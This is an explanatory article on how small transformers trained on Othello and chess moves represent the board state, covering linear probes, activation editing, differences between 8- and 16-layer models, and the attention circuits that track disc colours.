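# How transformers represent the state of a board game, and whether the mechanisms recur in larger models

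## Board games as a test of what a transformer computes

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of symbols and, in most uses, predicts the next one. Almost all large language models are transformers. Engineers choose the architecture and the training data, but training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does. Nobody writes down the method that results. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover that method by examining the network's internal computation.

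In much of this work, researchers train a small transformer on records of chess or Othello games and then trace how it uses a list of moves to predict the next one. Two of these networks come up often: Othello-GPT, from *Emergent World Representations* (2022) by Li, Hopkins and colleagues, and Chess-GPT, from Karvonen's *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024). Their eight-layer versions each have about 25 million weights, far fewer than a commercial language model. Researchers don't yet know how much of what they find in these networks also holds for larger transformers.

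Board games are useful for testing what a transformer computes because a short program can work out the correct state of the game after every move. No such program exists for ordinary prose. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2022) makes this case for chess, where the rules are deterministic and the list of moves is enough to compute the exact position. The game state is everything that determines which moves are legal. In chess, that means the piece on each square, whose turn it is, castling rights, and whether a pawn can capture en passant (a special capture that is legal for one turn only). *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) defines a family of Othello-like games by a starting board, a rule that maps a board to its legal moves, and a rule that maps a board and a move to the next board. A program built from these parts can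 label every position in every game, and researchers can check any claim about the network's internal record against the labels.

The network receives none of this. Othello-GPT's input is a string of labels for the 60 playable squares, and the labels don't indicate which squares are adjacent, such as B4 and C4. In 2022 Li and colleagues found that the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time after training on 20 million random games, compared with 93.29% before training. They trained another copy without any game that opens on C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time, so memory alone can't explain the result. A stricter measure is the total probability that the network assigns to illegal moves. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that this total grows over the game and reaches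 7.1% at move 58.

Legal moves do not show how a network computes them, so finding out requires examining the network's internals. Cao and colleagues cite work by Vafa and colleagues on an Othello-GPT trained on championship games. That model can predict a move after one opening and reject the same move after another opening that leads to the same board.

### One chess move through a transformer

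Toshniwal and colleagues trained a network that reads chess games one square at a time. If White moves the bishop on f1 after the opening 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.d4 h6, the network first reads thirteen tokens (the units that a transformer reads): e2, e4, e7, e5, g1, f3, b8, c6, d2, d4, h7, h6, f1. The last token gives the square of the piece that is about to move, and the network must predict where it lands. The legal answers are e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6. An answer of g1 would suggest that the network doesn't correctly represent what kind of piece is on f1, and an answer of g2 would suggest that it doesn't represent the pawn there.

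The network first replaces each token with a vector, here of 768 numbers, that also encodes the token's position in the sequence. This is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position to which every later part of the network adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets the layers pass information to one another.

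Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which copy information from one position to another. At every position i, a head multiplies the stream by three learned matrices to get a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It then compares the query at position i with the key at each position j and turns the scores into weights:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

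Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights are positive and sum to one, so the result rᵢ is a weighted average of the values. A fourth matrix converts rᵢ to the stream's size, and the head adds it to the stream. In a network that predicts the next token, j runs only over position i and the positions before it, because the later positions include the move being predicted.

In a hypothetical example, a head at the f1 token gives weight 0.5 to the opening token e2, 0.3 to d2 and 0.2 to f1 itself. It outputs the sum of the three tokens' values, each multiplied by its weight. From this sum, later parts of the model can compute that the pawns on e2 and d2 have left those squares. In some heads, known as averaging heads, the weights barely depend on the input.

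Heads in the same layer run in parallel and their outputs add up, so researchers can study them one at a time. They usually label each head by its layer and number, so L5H2 is head 2 in layer 5.

The second part of the layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which processes each position separately. It typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the result. For example, a neuron could become active only when a bishop is on f1 and e2 is empty, and then raise the score of e2 as a destination. Apart from a rescaling step before each part, the whole layer adds the outputs of the heads to the stream, then adds the output of the MLP layer to that sum.

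After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives the probabilities.

A programmer would track the board by updating it after each move. A transformer can't do this for a whole game because its layers are the only steps it runs in sequence. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) points out that updating an Othello board move by move would take about 60 layers, and Othello-GPT has eight. Othello-GPT has to compute the board state at every move in parallel, using fewer sequential steps. A network with more layers might use a different method.

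### Two kinds of model, two notations and the rule of Othello

Move-sequence models such as Othello-GPT and Chess-GPT read only the list of moves and must infer the board from it. Board-input models receive the current position instead. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) describe one such model, the network inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Each of the 64 squares is treated as a token, attention runs in both directions between squares, and the output is a logit for every pair of starting and landing squares that makes a possible move. Maia-3, a more recent family of networks that predict human moves, also has one token per square. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) feed it the current position, the seven before it, and the two players' ratings.

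Finding a record of the board inside Chess-GPT is a discovery because the network had to construct it from the moves. Leela's network receives the board as input, so the interesting question is how it uses the board. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, for instance, break down both the attention and the MLP layers of Leela's network to follow its tactical considerations. Attention heads carry information between moments of the game in a move-sequence model, and between squares in a board-input model.

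Chess-GPT reads games in PGN, the usual text format for chess records, which writes a knight's move from g1 to f3 as "Nf3". The notation gives the piece and the landing square but not the starting square, and for pawns it omits the piece letter too. The *PGN-Standard* calls for a starting file or rank only when two pieces of the same type could legally make the move. With white knights on c3 and g1, a move to e2 is "Nce2" or "Nge2". But if moving the c3 knight would expose the king on e1 to a black bishop on b4, only the g1 knight can legally move to e2. The move is then written "Ne2", and a reader needs the position to know which knight moved.

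UCI, the notation chess programs use to communicate with each other, instead gives both squares and omits the piece. The same knight move is "g1f3", so the reader has to remember what was standing on g1.

Models also tokenize the text differently. Chess-GPT uses one token per character, so "Nf3" takes three tokens, while the network of Toshniwal and colleagues uses one token per square. Allie, a 355-million-parameter model of human play that Monroe and colleagues use for comparison, has a single token for each of 1,968 possible moves.

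In Othello, a player places a disc on an empty square so that it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in an unbroken line between itself and another of the player's discs. The line can be horizontal, vertical or diagonal. All the trapped discs flip to the player's colour.

Othello starts with four discs in the centre and Black to move, and a player who can't flip any discs misses the turn. The flipping rule is short but awkward for a transformer, because a disc can change colour many times without another move to its square, as players place discs on the far side of the board. In chess, the last move to a square is usually enough to identify the piece on it.

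### Tools for looking inside

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's activations, the numbers the network produces as it runs. For each square of the chessboard, Karvonen multiplied the 512 numbers of the residual stream by a matrix with 13 columns, one for an empty square and one for each of the twelve kinds of piece. The column with the highest score was the probe's prediction, such as a white knight on f3. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it.

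The logit lens also reads activations without changing them. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the blogger nostalgebraist applied the network's final output matrix to the residual stream at earlier layers to see what the network would predict if it stopped there. In the bishop example, the lens might show that b5 is already the top prediction after layer 7 of 12.

The other tools change something and observe the result. Ablation removes a component's output, either by setting it to zero or by replacing it with its average over many inputs. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), Litman ablated a single attention head in the smallest Maia-3 network and found that the head suppresses aimless knight moves.

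Activation patching is more selective, because it copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, describes it as three passes through the network: a source run, a target run, and a repeat of the target run with one activation swapped in. In a chess example, the first move of the bishop game changes from e2e4 to g2g3 and the other moves stay the same, so the bishop can reach only g2 and h3. If copying one activation from the new game's run into the original's shifts the prediction from b5 towards g2, that activation carried information about which diagonal is open.

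Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of copying matters. Copying an activation from the altered game into the original shows whether it is necessary for the original answer, and copying the other way shows whether it is sufficient to restore that answer. For example, if one head records that the king has not moved, another records that the rook has not moved, and castling requires both, then spoiling either head's output breaks the prediction, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If instead two heads both record that e2 is empty, spoiling one may change nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the head does nothing. A network with many heads has more room for such duplicates.

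These experiments often aim to find a circuit, a set of components and connections that together carry out a computation that can be described. A chess circuit might consist of the heads that collect moves touching e2, the neurons that detect from those moves that e2 is empty, and the connections between them. A circuit can cover only part of the path from input to output. *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (Nanda, 2023) suggests treating the internal board as an intermediate result and studying separately the circuits that compute it from the moves and those that use it to choose a legal move.

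### What could recur in a larger model

The idea that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks goes back at least to *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020), which presented it as a claim for others to test. Nanda called work on Othello-GPT a bet that general principles of transformers would show up in a small one. He did not expect to find its specific circuits in GPT-3. He also cautioned that Othello has an exact solution, and that Othello-GPT probably has more capacity than it needs, while language models always have too little.

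"The same mechanism" can mean several things. Suppose, as an invented example, that head L2H3 in a small chess model finds the latest move that landed on a given square, and neurons in the same layer then record the piece. A larger model could store the same information, so that a probe can also read from it which piece stands on f3. It could use the same format, for instance by recording pieces as "mine" and "yours" rather than "white" and "black". It could use the same algorithm, looking up the latest arrival rather than, say, refining a rough board over several layers. Or it could have corresponding components, with one head finding the latest move rather than four heads each doing part of the search.

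Two models might store the same board but compute it in different ways, so a probe that works on both is weak evidence of a shared algorithm. Even when components do recur, they are hard to match, because a head's number only identifies it within its own network. Researchers also can't compare two models' residual streams number by number. As Elhage and colleagues note, rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the network's behaviour unchanged. A researcher therefore has to propose a counterpart, meaning a head, group of neurons or direction that seems to do the same job in the larger model, and then test it. Transfer is a stronger result than recurrence, because it requires an explanation made for one model to correctly predict both the behaviour and the internals of another.

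"Larger" is also ambiguous. More layers allow more sequential steps, a wider residual stream can hold more information at each position, and extra heads can divide a task or duplicate it. Longer training can change the mechanism without changing the model's size. A comparison is easiest to interpret when only one of these varies. Karvonen's two chess models nearly meet this condition, since they have 8 and 16 layers but the same width, number of heads per layer and training data. The three Maia-3 networks cover a wider range of sizes, at 5, 23 and 79 million parameters, but they take the board as input, so they don't need to reconstruct the current position from a list of moves.

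## How the board is stored, in small and larger models

To find out whether a move-sequence model keeps a record of the board, researchers train probes on its residual stream. For square i and layer l, Karvonen's probe on Chess-GPT computes

Pᵢ,ₗ = softmax(Aₗ · Wᵢ,ₗ)

Here Aₗ is the residual stream after layer l, Wᵢ,ₗ is the probe's 13-column matrix, and the softmax turns the 13 scores into probabilities. Each square has its own matrix at each layer. Karvonen fitted the matrices on 10,000 games and tested them on 10,000 others.

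A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of a network's activations, using fixed weights. The piece on a chess square is not a weighted sum of the moves so far, so a linear probe that reads it accurately shows that the network has already done most of the computation needed to identify it. Attention heads and neurons also begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so the next layer can read in one step anything a linear probe can.

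Probes on an 8-layer Chess-GPT with random weights still got 75.0% of squares right, partly because many squares are empty in most positions, so a probe's accuracy on the trained model should be compared with that baseline. A more powerful probe could also extract the list of moves from the activations and compute the board itself, as Nanda notes in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. Even a simple probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe decodes.

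### From black and white to mine and yours

In 2022 Li and colleagues trained linear probes to classify each Othello square as black, white or empty. The error rate never fell below 20.4%, not much better than the 26.7% they got from a network with random weights. They then tried a nonlinear probe with one hidden layer:

softmax(W₁ · ReLU(W₂ · x))

With a probe that used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the error rate in reading the board dropped to 1.7% after layer 7. The same kind of probe had an error rate above 25% on a network with random weights. Othello-GPT therefore seemed to store the board in a nonlinear form.

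A year later Nanda and colleagues found that earlier linear probes had done poorly because of how the discs were labelled. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both Black and White, and the rule for a legal move is the same for both players with the colours swapped. So they labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, a linear probe reached 90.9% accuracy in the earliest layer and 99.6% in the best layer.

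The old labels, black and white, failed because they depend on the product of two values, and a linear probe can read each value but can't multiply them. Let m be +1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black exactly when m × t = 1. The probe can still separate empty squares from filled ones, but it can do no better than chance on colour. About half the squares are filled on average over a game, so it should score around 75%, with 50% from empty squares and 25% from filled ones.

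In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) got a very similar result with their own eight-layer network. The table's two linear columns come from their network, and the nonlinear column comes from Li and colleagues. All figures are percentages of squares classified correctly.

| Layer | Nonlinear, black/white | Linear, black/white | Linear, mine/yours |
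|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.7 | 75.7 | 90.8 |
| 2 | 92.5 | 75.8 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 95.2 | 75.7 | 97.1 |
| 4 | 96.6 | 75.7 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 97.6 | 75.6 | 99.1 |
| 6 | 98.2 | 75.4 | 99.5 |
| 7 | 98.3 | 74.9 | 99.5 |
| 8 | 95.4 | 74.9 | 99.5 |

Karvonen's chess probes show that the network keeps a linear record of the pieces, but they don't show whether it stores them by colour or by owner. Karvonen used the mine/yours labels and got good results, but fitted one set of probes on White's moves and a separate set on Black's. When White is to move, every white piece is "mine", so within each set the two ways of labelling are the same.

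### Editing the record

If the network uses the record, changing it should change the predicted moves. Li and colleagues tested this by picking one square, say E6, and adjusting the activations until the probe read black there instead of white. The input moves stayed the same. Each adjustment was a step of gradient descent on the activations x, with the probe's own weights fixed:

x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x

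L measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board, and α sets the size of the step. Editing one layer was not enough, because the next layer partly restored the original disc from information the edit had not changed, so the edit was repeated at every layer from the fourth onwards.

Errors were counted by comparing the legal moves on the altered board with the same number of the network's top predictions. Each illegal move included and each legal move missed counted as one error. The edit reduced the average from 2.68 errors per position to 0.12. On a further 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06, which is hard to explain if the network had only memorised common patterns of moves.

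The mine/yours labels made editing much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's own direction to the stream at each layer:

x′ = x + α · p

where p is the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square. This cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc. They also found a direction for whether the latest move had flipped a disc. Subtracting it for one flipped disc reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so the network appears to use a record of recent changes as well as the current board.

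The same kind of edit works in a chess model. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained a 12-layer network on 94 million online games in UCI notation. After e2e4 d7d5, the network assigned a 75.8% probability to White's e4 pawn capturing on d5. The researchers then edited its internal representation by adding the directions for black pawns on d7 and e5 and subtracting those for black pawns on d5 and e7. The edited position matches the board after e2e4 e7e5, where the e4 pawn can't move. The network then assigned a 76% probability to moving the d2 pawn and almost none to moving the e4 pawn.

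In a larger test, they subtracted the direction for the piece the network was most likely to move, to simulate removing it from the board. Over nearly 500,000 edits, an average of 88.8% of the predicted probability went to moves that were legal without that piece. Adding random vectors of the same length left the network's top choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, so the effect depends on the edit's direction and not just its size.

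Davis and colleagues tried the same edits with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. These edits had almost no practical effect. They scored about 41%, and the network scored 41.0% with no edit, because some of its probability was already on moves by other pieces. The linear probes showed that the board record was still there, so an edit can fail more because of the tool than because of the network.

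### Eight layers and sixteen

Karvonen's 2024 comparison is the most direct test of whether a larger chess network also stores the board. Both versions of Chess-GPT trained on 16 million human games for the same number of passes. The opponent in the table is Stockfish, a chess engine whose lowest level has a rating of about 1300.

| | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 25 million | 50 million |
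| Legal moves | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Score against Stockfish level 0 | 46% | 64% |
| Best probe accuracy per square | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| Layer where accuracy peaks | 6 | 12 |
| Moves legal on the edited board, without the edit | 41.0% | 40.5% |
| Moves legal on the edited board, with the edit | 90.4% | 92.0% |

For the last two rows, Karvonen deleted a piece that the network was about to move, in 5,000 positions, and sampled five moves from each. The edit worked about equally well in both networks, and the 12-layer network of Davis and colleagues gave similar figures on a related measure. Both of Karvonen's edited networks still made illegal moves 8% to 10% of the time. The edits also had side effects. For example, deleting a pawn on c2 made the probe's readings of the other pawns less distinct. When Karvonen tried a range of edit strengths for each position, at least one strength produced legal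 moves in about 98% of positions, so many of the failures came from using the same strength for every position.

The 16-layer network represents the board slightly more accurately than the 8-layer network, but does so at a later layer. Accuracy peaks three-quarters of the way through both networks. At layer 6, where the 8-layer network is most accurate, the 16-layer network does not yet have a comparably accurate representation. The deeper network spreads the computation of the board over twice as many layers, although Karvonen had expected that the most efficient approach would be to compute the board as early as possible and use the remaining layers to choose a move.

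Both networks also store an estimate of the players' skill. A linear probe distinguished games between players rated below 1550 from games between players rated above 2050 with 88.6% accuracy in the smaller network and 90.5% in the larger. It was most accurate at the final layer of each. Karvonen then had the networks play Stockfish from positions reached by 20 random moves. Adding a vector for high skill to their activations raised the smaller network's score from 15.7% to 31.3% and the larger one's from 16.7% to 43.2%. The larger network seems to have had more unused playing ability.

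### One wrong square spoils a board

An accuracy of 99.6% per square sounds nearly perfect, but a chess position has 64 squares. If errors on different squares were independent, the chance of reading the whole board correctly would be

0.996⁶⁴ ≈ 0.77

If errors on different squares were independent, a probe with 99.6% accuracy per square would get the whole board right about 77% of the time (0.996⁶⁴ ≈ 0.77), compared with 56% for a probe with 99.1% accuracy (0.991⁶⁴ ≈ 0.56). Half a percentage point per square could therefore mean about 21 points per board. Real errors are probably not independent. For example, a probe that places a knight on the wrong square gets two squares wrong at once. When errors cluster like this, more boards are fully correct than the formula predicts. Legal moves often depend on one particular square, such as the one between a rook and the king, and the average over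 all squares can hide a mistake there.

Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, trained networks to output the full game state and the move counters after every move, as 75 labels. They counted a state as correct only if all 75 labels were correct. They compared a transformer with three recurrent networks, which update a stored state after each move. They increased width and depth together, from one layer and about 3 million parameters to six layers and about 40 million.

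The transformer did much worse than the recurrent networks at one and two layers. With four layers, all of the architectures got between 99.85% and 99.94% of states in human games completely right. In games of random legal moves, cut to the same lengths, they got 92.51% to 98.06% right with four layers and 96.60% to 99.03% with six. Larger networks were better on both kinds of game, but the remaining errors rarely appeared in human games. These networks were trained on the correct board states, so the results show what a network of a given size can compute. A network trained only on moves might keep a less complete record, because it needs only the information about the board that helps it predict the next move.

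Comparing probe accuracies from different papers is risky. The best probes of Davis and colleagues reached 95% per square, around layers 7 and 8 of 12, well below Karvonen's 99.1% on a smaller network. But the two networks take different notation as input, and the researchers fitted their probes on different samples of positions, so the gap is weak evidence about how network size affects accuracy.

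### Down to one layer and one head

Hazineh and colleagues trained Othello networks with one to eight layers and either one or eight attention heads per layer. Even the smallest, with one layer and one head, predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and the larger ones passed 99%. All of them held a linear mine/yours record of the board. The record's accuracy at a given layer hardly depended on how many layers came after it. For example, it was about as accurate in the first layer of a one-layer network as in the first layer of an eight-layer one.

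This differs from the chess result, where the same layer held a less accurate board in the deeper network. Perhaps Othello networks build their record of the board in as few layers as possible and deeper ones continue from there, while chess networks spread the work over the layers available. The studies differ in game, notation and range of depth, and it is not yet known which difference matters. Comparing 8-layer and 16-layer Othello networks would help.

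Hazineh and colleagues also tested where in the network the stored board affects the prediction. They took a position and two possible next moves that lead to different boards. They ran the network on one move, changed the activations at one layer until the probe decoded the board from the other move, and checked whether the network's output now resembled its output after that other move. In the eight-layer network, the edit worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. It had no visible effect in the last two layers, although the probe was close to its most accurate there. A network with four layers and one head gave similar results. In the one-layer networks, the edit did nothing.

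The one-layer result is less mysterious than it may seem. In such a network the probe reads the stream after the only layer, and all that remains is the output matrix, which takes a weighted sum. Whether a move is legal depends on combinations of squares, so there is no step left that could work it out from the board. The same reasoning applies to the end of a deep network. Karvonen's edits to single layers of the 8-layer Chess-GPT fit this picture:

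| Edited layer | Legal moves on the edited board |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% |
| 3 | 47.6% |
| 4 | 73.4% |
| 5 | 85.5% |
| 6 | 77.2% |
| 7 | 56.8% |
| 8 | 42.5% |

Editing the last layer is barely better than making no edit, which gave 41.0%. Editing the fifth layer alone is almost as good as editing several layers together.

### Evidence that the record is not the whole story

Depth also matters for the main negative result. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess networks, each with 12 layers and 86 million parameters, on six sets of games with four training methods. They then tested each network against opponents that made only legal moves but tried to provoke an illegal reply. One opponent chose the legal move that maximized the board probe's error. If the network relied on the information the probe reads,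 this attack should have worked well.

Against a network trained in the usual way on 10 million random games, the attack on the probe produced an illegal move in 54.1% of games, compared with 67.3% for an opponent that moved at random. When the attack succeeded, only 14.4% of the illegal moves would have been legal on the board that the probe read. In most cases, then, the network made an illegal move even though its activations held enough information to rule that move out. Balogh and Jelasity concluded that the board read by the probe has little causal connection to the predicted move.

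Their probes read only the last layer, though, where Karvonen and Hazineh and colleagues also found that edits had little or no effect. The results are compatible if the middle layers use the board to compute legal moves and the later layers retain it without using it. Balogh and Jelasity's finding is a good reason not to explain a network's move with a last-layer probe, but it doesn't overturn the successful edits in the middle layers.

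In the strongest attack, the opponent looked one move ahead and chose the position in which the network gave the most probability to an illegal move. This led the same network to make an illegal move in 97.2% of games, although networks in its group made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary test games. Either the network's record of the board or its use of that record fails in positions that ordinary testing rarely reaches.

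Othello-GPT also shows signs of a second way of finding legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which the probes got all 64 squares right with the earliest layer at which the top predictions, read with the logit lens, were exactly the legal moves. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes appeared before the complete board did, and this became more common towards the end of the game. It still happened when the probes had to be right only about the squares that made those moves legal. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut may often be enough. But edits to the board record after move 30 still worked, cutting errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network seems to use both methods.

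### Different move orders

The openings 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 and 1.Nf3 Nc6 2.e4 e5 put the same pieces on the same squares. If a network accurately represents the board, its internal state should be much the same after either opening. Davis and colleagues tested this by taking 200,000 move sequences and selecting positions that at least ten different sequences reached. They compared the activations by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

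When different move sequences led to the same position, their activations were more alike at every layer than those for positions in general. The excess similarity was 0.04 before the first layer, 0.58 after layer 8 and 0.70 after layer 12. The researchers describe the network as path independent, but their test shows only that these activations are more similar than average, not that they are identical. Sequences that reach the same position also tend to share most of their moves, which could make their activations similar even if the network did not represent the board. A stricter test would compare these sequences with others that share just as many moves but end in different positions. In the last layers, activations may also be similar because the same position calls for the same predictions, and activations that produce similar predictions are likely to be similar themselves.

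### One format for different rules

*MetaOthello* tests whether a network that learns two games keeps a separate record for each. The researchers trained eight-layer networks on mixtures of ordinary Othello and one of three variants. In NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. In DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, and a player may move to any square next to one of their own discs. Iago is ordinary Othello with the square labels scrambled.

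Probes fitted for each game on the same mixed network had similar directions for Othello and NoMidFlip, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the early and late layers. For DelFlank, the similarity to Othello was only about 0.67, but Othello's probes could still edit DelFlank boards almost as well as DelFlank's own, so the network uses largely the same directions for both games' boards.

The directions for Iago and Othello had a similarity of only 0.03 when compared directly. The researchers then found the single rotation that best aligned the two sets, which raised the similarity to 0.98. Rotating random directions into alignment raised it only to 0.68. They fitted another rotation on the activations themselves and applied it while the network was reading ordinary Othello games. Rotating any layer except the last made the network predict the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly.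 Two representations of the board can therefore have the same structure even when a direct comparison shows almost no similarity.

The network only partly shares its board directions between games. The same moves can be legal in both Othello and NoMidFlip but produce different boards, and the network's directions for the two games diverge most on the squares where the boards are most likely to differ. Adding a vector for "this is NoMidFlip" at layer 5 shifted the network towards moves legal in that game, while the same edit at other layers did little. Sequences that fit both Othello and DelFlank become extremely rare after about 12 moves, and on these sequences the network mostly stops tracking the DelFlank board. The DelFlank probe at layer 5 was right on about 67% of their squares, against 99% for the Othello probe. All of these results come from networks of one size, and the directions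 are shared within a single network, so the results don't show that separately trained networks would share a format.

The same moves produce different boards in Othello and NoMidFlip, so at least part of the calculation has to differ. But the network stores both boards in nearly the same directions, which shows that a shared format doesn't imply a shared method. Telling the methods apart requires tracing how the heads and neurons turn moves into a board.

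## How attention heads gather earlier moves by averaging

Many attention heads in Othello and chess networks seem to be averaging heads. Their weights depend mostly on a move's position in the sequence and very little on which move it was. Because the weights are nearly fixed, the head's output rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ is close to a fixed linear function of the values at earlier positions. Such a head can add up evidence from the whole game in one step, but it can't apply a condition such as "only if the square is empty", so the MLP layers have to do that.

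### Heads that follow one player

In 2023 Hazineh and colleagues sorted the 64 attention heads of their eight-layer Othello network by which moves each one attends to. "Mine" heads attend to moves by the player about to move, and "theirs" heads to moves by the player who has just moved. A few heads attend only to the first move of the game, or only to one of the last two moves. The table gives each type's share of the heads in a layer, as rounded percentages.

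| Layer | Mine | Theirs | First or last move | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 25 | 0 | 38 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 87 | 13 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 62 | 25 | 13 | 0 |
| 6 | 50 | 38 | 0 | 13 |
| 7 | 10 | 12 | 29 | 49 |
| 8 | 0 | 26 | 49 | 24 |

All the heads in layers 3 and 4 and most in layers 5 and 6 are one-player heads, which are much less common after layer 6. In early layers they attend to moves from the whole game, and in later layers only to the most recent moves. Hazineh and colleagues suspect that the model's representation of the board is largely complete from layer 5 onwards. This fits with Cao and colleagues' (2026) decision to read Othello-GPT's residual stream after layer 5, where probes are highly accurate. One-player heads also appear in a single-layer network, so they don't depend on depth.

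The labels "mine" and "yours" explain why a network would separate the two players. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) assigns a black disc to the current player at odd time steps and to the opponent at even ones. A disc that stays black for four moves, starting at an odd step, is therefore labeled mine, yours, mine, yours. A head that averaged all four equally would get zero because the opposite labels cancel.

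Let sⱼ be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move after move j, and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. If the disc keeps its colour from move j to move i, and nobody misses a turn, then

sᵢ = (−1)ⁱ⁻ʲ · sⱼ

A "theirs" head attends to positions an even number of moves back, where the labels are the same as now, so it can copy them. A "mine" head attends to positions an odd number of moves back, where the labels are swapped, so it has to write "mine" wherever it reads "theirs". Each head needs only one rule, which training can build into its value and output matrices.

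The network also has to distinguish odd positions from even ones. In a 2025 blog post on a small network for 6×6 Othello, Wong found that a linear probe could tell them apart with 100% accuracy from partway through the first layer until the seventh. By the third layer, the method Wong used could no longer read the network's original encoding of the exact position.

Missed turns are a problem for this arrangement because Othello-GPT's input has no token for them. After a missed turn, the odd and even positions swap players, so a head with a fixed alternating pattern attends to the wrong player's moves from before the missed turn. Another part of the network then has to correct the labels.

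### The previous colour circuit

Copying labels is enough for a disc that never changes colour, but most Othello discs do. The previous colour circuit is a proposed account of how Othello-GPT's heads handle this. In each layer it has four steps:

1. The residual stream at each earlier position already holds a partial board from the layers below, with a marker on every disc that the move at that position flipped.
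2. The heads average these earlier streams, with weights that hardly vary between games and get smaller for more distant moves.
3. Each head writes an owner for the discs it covers, and the flip marker has the largest effect on what it writes. Different heads cover different regions of the board.
4. The MLP layer adds the newest disc and flips the discs that it traps.

After step 3 the stream holds the colour each disc had just before the latest move, which gives the circuit its name.

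Steps 2 and 3 work together because of a simple fact about Othello: a disc changes to the other colour every time it flips, so its successive colours alternate. Count each placement or flip to black as +1 and each one to white as −1, and suppose the heads give these moves the weights w₁ < w₂ < … < wₙ, with the largest weight on the latest. The weighted sum is then

±(wₙ − wₙ₋₁ + wₙ₋₂ − …)

and its sign is always the sign of the latest event. In an invented example, a disc arrives as black with weight 0.1, flips to white with weight 0.2 and flips back to black with weight 0.3. The sum is 0.1 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.2, so the disc is black. With equal weights the first two events would have cancelled, and the network couldn't have told that the disc was white at that point. Real heads are messier, since they also pass on the colours of discs that did not flip.

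The circuit's author gives an example from an actual game, numbering layers and moves from zero. At move 19, the stream entering layer 1 recorded D3 as "yours" (the opponent's), which at that point meant white. This was wrong for the board before move 19, because move 16 had flipped D3 to black. The attention heads changed the entry to "mine", and the largest contribution came from position 16, where layer 0 had already recorded the flip. Move 19 itself flipped D3 back to white, and a neuron in the MLP layer then changed the entry back to "yours".

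In this example the record at move 18 was also wrong, so copying the board from the previous position alone would have repeated the error. Averaging over the last ten or so moves can correct for one wrong record. A method that updated the board strictly one move at a time would carry an early mistake through to the end.

To test the circuit on 64,000 games, the author reduced the residual stream to the "flipped", "mine" and "yours" directions plus the average stream. The author then ran the attention layer on this reduced input and compared the owner that a probe read from its output with the one it read from the normal output. The two agreed on 81.8% of occupied squares. For some combinations of layer, move number and square, agreement reached 97%. With only the "flipped" direction, agreement was 76.8%.

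The author calls the circuit a rough approximation because the network does something more complicated. The circuit disagreed with the network's attention output on nearly one square in five, and agreement depended heavily on the layer, how far the game had gone, and whether the square was at the edge of the board. A random guess between two owners would agree about half the time, so 81.8% agreement is well above chance but far from a full account. The test left out the direction for a newly placed disc, and including it might have raised the score. The score also measures only agreement with the attention output, which can itself be wrong about the board.

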